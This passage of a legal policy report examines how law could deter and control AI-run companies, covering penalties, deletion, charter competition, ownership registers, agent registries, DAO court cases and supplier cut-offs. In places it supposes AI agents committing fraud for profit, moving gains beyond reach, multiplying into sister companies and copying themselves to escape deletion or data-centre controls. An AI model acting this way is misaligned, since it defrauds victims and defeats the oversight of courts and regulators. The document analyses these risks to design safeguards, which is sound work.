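| AI-run company with $500,000, which still holds the gain | $2.5 million | $500,000 | No |
| AI-run company with $500,000, which has moved the gain elsewhere | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |

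Prison explains the difference between the first two companies, as Markovic's account of Hoel and Aguirre suggests it would. But with these numbers, prison deters the owner only if it follows more than 80 per cent of convictions. If only half of convictions led to prison, the owner's expected loss would fall to $1.7 million and the fraud would be worth committing.

Better detection could replace prison for a company with enough money. The AI-run company with $10 million would be deterred if the chance of conviction rose above one in three, and complete records might achieve that if somebody outside the company checked them. The company with $500,000 would be deterred only if the chance rose above 80 per cent, assuming it still held the gain. If it had moved the gain out of reach, even certain conviction would not deter it, because it could never lose as much as it had made. A higher fine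 would not help in either $500,000 case, since the company could not pay the existing one. Zucca found the corresponding problem in civil liability.

The calculation assumes that whoever makes the decision cares about the penalty. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI systems have no body or feelings through which punishment could affect them. A fine can still work through a human owner, who loses money and can replace the AI model. In a company with no owner, a fine works only if the program needs money for its goals and takes the risk of a fine into account. Some AI agents might also refuse to commit fraud however profitable it is, as GPT-6 Astra's honest record in the vending simulations suggests. The calculation therefore describes the danger from an agent that considers only profit.

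### Fines, seizure, dissolution and deletion

Courts can already fine a company all its net assets, and federal sentencing guidelines advise judges to do so when an organisation operated mainly for a criminal purpose. For an AI-run company with a genuine business, probation might be more useful. A federal court can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years and make it accept outside checks. The conditions could include changing its AI model or letting a monitor read its logs.

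Seizing assets avoids much of the difficulty of proving a guilty mind. In civil forfeiture, the American government brings a case against the property itself and can take the proceeds of a crime without convicting anyone. It only has to show that the property is more likely than not connected to crime. This would suit a company with nobody to put on trial, and freezing the company's bank account could immediately stop it from trading. But taking only the proceeds deters very little. A fraudster who makes $2 million and has a one in five chance of losing it still expects to keep $1.6 million on average.

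Prosecutors could seek dissolution more freely against a company with no staff, because no employees would lose their jobs, although creditors and customers could still suffer. When a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Dissolution adds to the deterrent only if the company has something to lose by closing, such as a licence or a good reputation. A company whose program could start again the next day under a new name would lose little more than a registration fee.

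Hallevy compares deleting an AI system to the death penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar for a different reason in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms developed from users' pictures without proper consent. That remedy suits a model that belongs to the offending company. If Luna committed a crime, a court could hardly order Anthropic to delete a model that thousands of innocent customers use.

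The court could instead order the deletion of Luna's memory and instructions. This would stop Luna, but the same model with similar instructions might behave the same way, and anyone with a backup could restore the original. Gervais and Nay warn that agents can "shape shift" into new copies, which makes later punishment ineffective. Deletion would also destroy what may be the best evidence of why the crime happened, so a court might do better to suspend the system and save its state for investigators.

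## Whether one country's rules can hold when companies can move and multiply

A court can fine an AI-run company or seize its property in the court's jurisdiction, but usually only the country or state where the company was formed can close it permanently. If a country has strict rules on AI-run companies, most of those trading there may therefore be formed elsewhere. Whether the country's rules hold depends on how much of the law that applies to a company is set where it was formed, and how much is set where it does business.

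### The law a company carries with it

The internal affairs doctrine leaves a company's governance to the law of the place where it was formed. This is sensible, because a company with shareholders in forty states could not elect its directors under forty sets of rules.

LoPucki thinks the doctrine's name is misleading, because the law of the place of formation also governs matters that affect outsiders. That law determines who may form a company, what they must reveal about themselves and how much humans must take part in running it. It also often determines whether a victim can make the owners pay, even though a Californian cheated by a Delaware company never agreed to Delaware's rules.

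Founders can form a company almost anywhere without moving its business, and governments earn fees from companies formed under their laws, so governments compete to attract them. This is called charter competition. The law professor Roberta Romano described it in 1993 as the "genius of American corporate law", because states that want the fees have a reason to keep their laws useful to investors. LoPucki replies that companies generally want as little regulation as possible, so the place that restricts them least will win.

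Europe's experience partly supports LoPucki. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark, even if the owners had chosen Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. British companies soon made up more than a tenth of new companies in Germany, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. But Germany kept its rule that directors must be human beings, so competition does not remove every safeguard.

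People on opposite sides of the debate rely on the doctrine. Bayern concludes that one permissive state is enough for autonomous companies to exist, and that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could now prevent them. LoPucki argues that rules against such companies cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts them. Delaware's officials say a ban would drive the business offshore. All of them assume that other places will keep accepting any company the most permissive place creates.

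A company can also change its governing law after it is formed. LoPucki surveyed eight foreign legal systems and found that all but China and Japan had at least one legal route for companies to move in and out.

### What a host country can refuse

Countries defer to one another's company law mostly by choice. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize property on its territory and make obeying its rules a condition of doing business there. An American state may exclude an outside company from local business as long as the exclusion does not interfere with interstate commerce. This limit could defeat a California law requiring every company that sells to Californians to have a human in charge. The Delaware Supreme Court has gone further and held that the Constitution requires the internal affairs doctrine. Congress has much more freedom because it can regulate interstate and foreign commerce.

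California, Japan and India already apply some of their own company law to certain companies formed elsewhere. LoPucki thinks these rules would hardly affect an AI-run company, because they deal with matters such as shareholder meetings, which mean little when software makes the decisions. He is right about the existing rules, but a legislature that can impose rules on shareholder meetings could, in principle, also impose one on human control.

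Germany has a stronger rule, the "real seat" doctrine, which several European countries use. It requires a company to be formed in the country from which it is run. Treaties stop Germany from applying this to companies from the rest of the European Union and probably to American ones. British companies lost the EU's protection after Brexit, and in 2021 a Munich appeal court held that a British limited company run from Germany no longer counted as a limited company there. The owners of such a company can be personally liable for its debts.

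That would seriously threaten the human owner of an AI-run company. If the company had no owner, nobody would be left to pay, but the company might still lose the power to own property or sue in its own name. The treaties also cover so many countries that the doctrine now applies to relatively few companies.

Securities law shows that a rule can apply regardless of where a company was formed. Anyone who controls more than 5 per cent of the voting shares of a company listed in the United States must disclose their identity, wherever they come from. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity could not control a listed company and hide its nature without committing securities fraud. Most AI-run companies would be private, so this rule would not affect them, but a rule tied to bank accounts or online sales could work similarly.

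### What Wyoming and the Marshall Islands require

Wyoming passed the best-known DAO law in 2021. It lets a DAO register as an LLC, mainly to protect token holders from liability for the DAO's debts. Dilendorf and Tabba (2021), in *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC*, explain that the founding document may make the DAO either member-managed or "algorithmically managed". If this document conflicts with the DAO's smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), the smart contracts prevail.

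The law as passed in 2021 required every DAO to keep a registered agent in Wyoming, and it allowed an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if its programs could be updated. The second safeguard matters because a court order to change a program is useless if nobody can change it. But the guide mentions no duty to have a human in charge who answers for what the program does, and the person who forms the DAO need not be a member.

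The Marshall Islands followed in 2022 with a law that also treats DAOs as LLCs and allows software to manage them. It requires a registered agent in the islands. Registration involves identity checks on people with large stakes, but small holders can remain anonymous. The thousands of sister companies in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario might therefore have some identified people behind them, but those people may not be able to stop the software.

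A registered agent does even less to identify the people behind a company. In Delaware, the agent passes legal papers to an individual the company has named as its contact. LoPucki found nothing in the state's corporation law that required the agent or the contact to know who ultimately owned the company. The arrangement makes a company easy to sue, but an investigator who visits the agent may learn only an email address.

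### Registers of beneficial owners

The main international standard on hidden company ownership comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which asks countries to ensure that authorities can quickly identify a company's beneficial owners. FATF strengthened the standard in 2022 to call for a register held by a public body or an equally effective alternative. It cannot pass laws, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more suspicious of customers from those countries.

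LoPucki points out that FATF's definition of a beneficial owner does not account for a company ultimately controlled by software. Still, if such a company had to name an owner, it would have to either admit that it had no human controller or commit fraud by naming a false one. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that the name was false than to prove what an AI agent intended.

The United States created a register of this kind and then largely abandoned it. In 2018 LoPucki thought reform was not politically viable, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress nevertheless passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later, and companies began to report in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and said it would delete the information that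 Americans had already supplied (US Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

The remaining reporting duty covers only companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in a state or tribal jurisdiction, according to the law firm Troutman. These companies report only their foreign owners. A self-owning LLC formed in Delaware would not have to file a report, while a similar company formed in the Marshall Islands might have to if it registered in California. The rule does not cover a foreign company that sells to Americans without registering in any state.

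The Treasury described the change as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses, and most of the companies it exempts are surely harmless. But it hurts investigators, who said in a World Bank study quoted by LoPucki that registries are generally their most valuable and accessible source. FATF criticised "serious gaps" in American law in 2016 and raised the country's rating in 2024 because of the act. The act remains in force, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that domestic reporting has not necessarily ended for good. A later administration could try to restore domestic reporting, but would have to collect the deleted data again.

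The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. From 10 July 2027, a regulation will set common rules for identifying anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or controls it by other means. If a company can find no such person, it must say so, explain why and name its senior managers. Nominee directors and shareholders must disclose that they are nominees. An AI-run company with no human owner or manager would therefore have no one to name, which a bank or registry could treat as a reason to investigate.

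The European rules also apply to some companies formed elsewhere. A foreign company must enter its beneficial owners in an EU register if it buys land in the EU or wins a public contract there, and in some cases if it becomes a customer of a European bank. This largely avoids the internal affairs doctrine, because the duty comes from the land, the contract or the bank account. It is the closest existing model for the rule that Hoel and Aguirre want, although it only requires a company to disclose who controls it, not to have a person in control.

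### How often anyone checked

A register is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and such checks did poorly in their best-known test. In the experiment behind *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies while keeping their identities private. They emailed corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients, and varied details such as the sender's apparent country to see whether the firms treated riskier customers more strictly.

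LoPucki reports that the team sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents at all. American providers had the world's lowest rate of compliance with the requirement for notarised identification, and Delaware's had the lowest rate in the United States. Providers in well-known tax havens did better than those in many rich countries.

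Most of these exchanges ended with an email, so a provider that seemed lax might still have asked for a passport before taking payment. In a smaller trial published in 2011, Sharman approached 54 providers in 22 countries and received 45 valid replies. Seventeen were willing to form a company without independently confirming his identity. He then formed two companies to test whether the providers would follow through, and they did.

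Both experiments are more than a decade old, so they don't measure how providers behave under today's rules. They also tested whether a provider would identify a customer, not whether it would notice that the customer was software. Noticing this is probably harder, because a person can present a genuine passport on behalf of an AI agent.

The United Kingdom has since moved part of the checking from private firms to the state. Since November 2025, new company directors have had to prove their identity, either directly to the registry, Companies House, or through an authorised provider. The requirement is being extended to existing directors and people with significant control. This comes close to LoPucki's recommendation that governments should check identity documents themselves. The checks make invented directors much harder to register, but cannot show whether a real director makes the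 company's decisions.

### Registering the software

If company registers cannot show who makes the decisions, governments could register AI agents as well. Hoel and Aguirre's number plates would link each agent to a human supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a more elaborate system, in which an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified legal person. Before an agent acted, software would check the proposed act against machine-readable versions of the relevant contracts and laws. If the responsible person or an authority withdrew permission, the system would stop recognising the agent's right to act.

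The paper argues that existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and that somebody's computer system authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. A register would help most when agents from several companies work together and each company blames the others.

This approach has an advantage over company law because the registration would belong to the agent, wherever the company was formed. If a company moved from Wyoming to the Marshall Islands, the agent it used would still be registered. But a "legal person" can be a company. If the law allowed a company to be the responsible person, an AI-run company could be registered as responsible for its own manager, and no human would be identified. Hoel and Aguirre's version avoids this problem by requiring a human supervisor.

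The larger difficulty is that unregistered agents would still exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework among its limits, and the system still needs testing in practice. Number plates work on cars because the police can stop a car without one. For AI agents, only the businesses whose services they use could enforce registration, by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. The paper therefore proposes that organisations admit only registered agents and that governments make registration a condition of taking part in the economy.

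### Ooki DAO and the problem of whom to sue

American courts have already dealt with organisations whose defenders said that nobody was in charge. The first important case concerned a platform where people bet borrowed money on cryptocurrency prices. An ordinary LLC, bZeroX, ran it until August 2021, when control passed to a DAO later named Ooki. Its token holders could then vote to change the software or spend the money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

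When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, it could not find an address or anyone authorised to accept the papers. It delivered them through the help chat box and discussion forum on Ooki's website, and someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit in a forum post. Four outside groups, including two investment firms, argued that a DAO is a technology and cannot be sued. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), because token holders controlled the platform and the CFTC was suing them as a group. He also had the agency serve the two founders, who held tokens.

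Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, so Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats Ooki as an unincorporated association, and therefore as a "person" under the law on derivatives. Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also banned further violations and ordered the website's removal, which he thought might be "the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

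Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that the order against Ooki DAO extended to web hosts and domain-name services but did not require anyone to shut down the programs on the blockchain. Lawyers quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* thought a default judgment had limited power as a precedent.

The case suggests that an AI-run company would gain nothing by ignoring a lawsuit. If it had registered as an LLC, it would also be much easier to serve than Ooki, because it would have a registered agent. The ruling is less helpful against an AI system that trades without a company. Orrick could call Ooki an association because people had joined together to run it, but a single program with no people behind it is not an association.

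### Lido and the partners who did not mean to be partners

The next case was about who should pay for an investor's losses. Lido DAO pools people's cryptocurrency and uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, which earns a reward. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company called Dolphin CL argued on Lido's side that Lido was just autonomous software.

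In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria was unpersuaded. He noted that, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 employees. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they do not intend to, and partners do not have limited liability. The judge therefore let Samuels proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to manage Lido. He dismissed the claim against a fourth because the complaint did not show that it was a partner.

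Chhabria was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, so he had to assume the complaint was true. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), which concerned the platform that became Ooki, another judge in California had similarly let plaintiffs go ahead with a claim that token holders were partners.

These rulings give investors a strong reason to put an AI-run business into a registered company. If several people set an AI agent to work and share the profits without registering a company, a court could make each of them liable for everything the agent does. Supporters of Wyoming's law wanted to protect DAO members from this liability. It would not arise with Bayern's memberless LLC, which is a registered company and has no owners.

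### Van Loon and software that nobody controls

A third case went against the government. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency, which makes payments hard to trace. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the Treasury put it under sanctions. Americans could no longer lawfully use it, and six users sued.

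In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law allows it to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that the programs at issue were not property, because their developers had made them unchangeable and nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The judges acknowledged that the programs could do harm, but thought that Congress should close the gap.

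The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, but the people who had built it could still be prosecuted. A Dutch court had sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

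*Van Loon* would probably do little to protect an AI-run company from sanctions. The programs in that case escaped sanctions because nobody owned them, whereas the point of giving an AI system a company is that the company can own things. A government could block the company's bank account and equipment as it would anyone else's. The ruling also shows the value of Wyoming's original rule that an algorithmically managed DAO must use programs that can be updated, since such programs are much less likely to end up beyond anyone's control.

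The harder case would be an AI agent that had no company and that nobody could change. Even this agent would differ from Tornado Cash, a blockchain program that thousands of computers around the world keep available. An AI agent needs substantial computing power on particular machines, and a court can order the owner of each machine to switch it off.

### Cutting off money, computing power and models

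Orrick's order to remove Ooki's website worked through businesses that had done nothing wrong but whose services Ooki needed. A proposal on the forum of Lido, another DAO, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that staying silent had not helped Ooki and that orders against third parties had dismantled part of its infrastructure. The risk of similar orders against Lido's suppliers gave its members a reason to answer a lawsuit they might otherwise have ignored.

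An AI-run company depends on suppliers such as banks, payment firms, cloud hosts and, unless it runs its own model, an AI developer. Any of these could stop the company from trading within hours by cutting off its service, wherever the company was formed and without proof of a guilty mind. This would also work better than company law against a company that multiplies. A court has to deal with a hundred sister companies one at a time, but if they all use the same model through linked accounts, the provider can close those accounts all at once.

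Banks and payment firms are the strongest of these controls for a company that needs ordinary money. They must already, by law, know their customers, and FATF's standards push most countries towards similar rules. Updating those standards, as Hoel and Aguirre suggest, could therefore affect banks in most of the world.

Model providers can see more of what a company is doing than its bank can, but they have fewer legal duties to identify their customers. Cloud hosts control the machines but see less of the content. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would have given them a duty like a bank's. Controls on hosts and developers are weakest against downloadable models on privately owned computers. Citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* also warns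 that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

Suppliers can also make mistakes or act for bad reasons. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of a crime. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95 per cent of its revenue, yet it survived. Payment firms can therefore do great damage without a trial, but even they may not be able to shut down a determined organisation.

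Control through suppliers works better than company law for stopping harm quickly, because a company can choose among many registries but cannot as easily do without money and computing power. It works less well for deciding who pays. Closing an account does not compensate anyone and may leave honest customers without goods they have paid for, so victims still need a defendant with assets and rules about who is responsible for that defendant.

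The two also depend on each other, because a supplier can refuse a company with no responsible human only if it can find out who controls the company. A European bank will soon be able to check a customer's answers against a register that follows common rules across the Union, while an American bank has to rely much more on what the customer says. Congress could require banks, large cloud hosts and model providers to refuse companies that cannot name a person with real control. This would cover companies from the Marshall Islands as well as Delaware. The law would need to allow a quick court appeal, because an honest company that lost its bank account by mistake could fail before an ordinary lawsuit ended.
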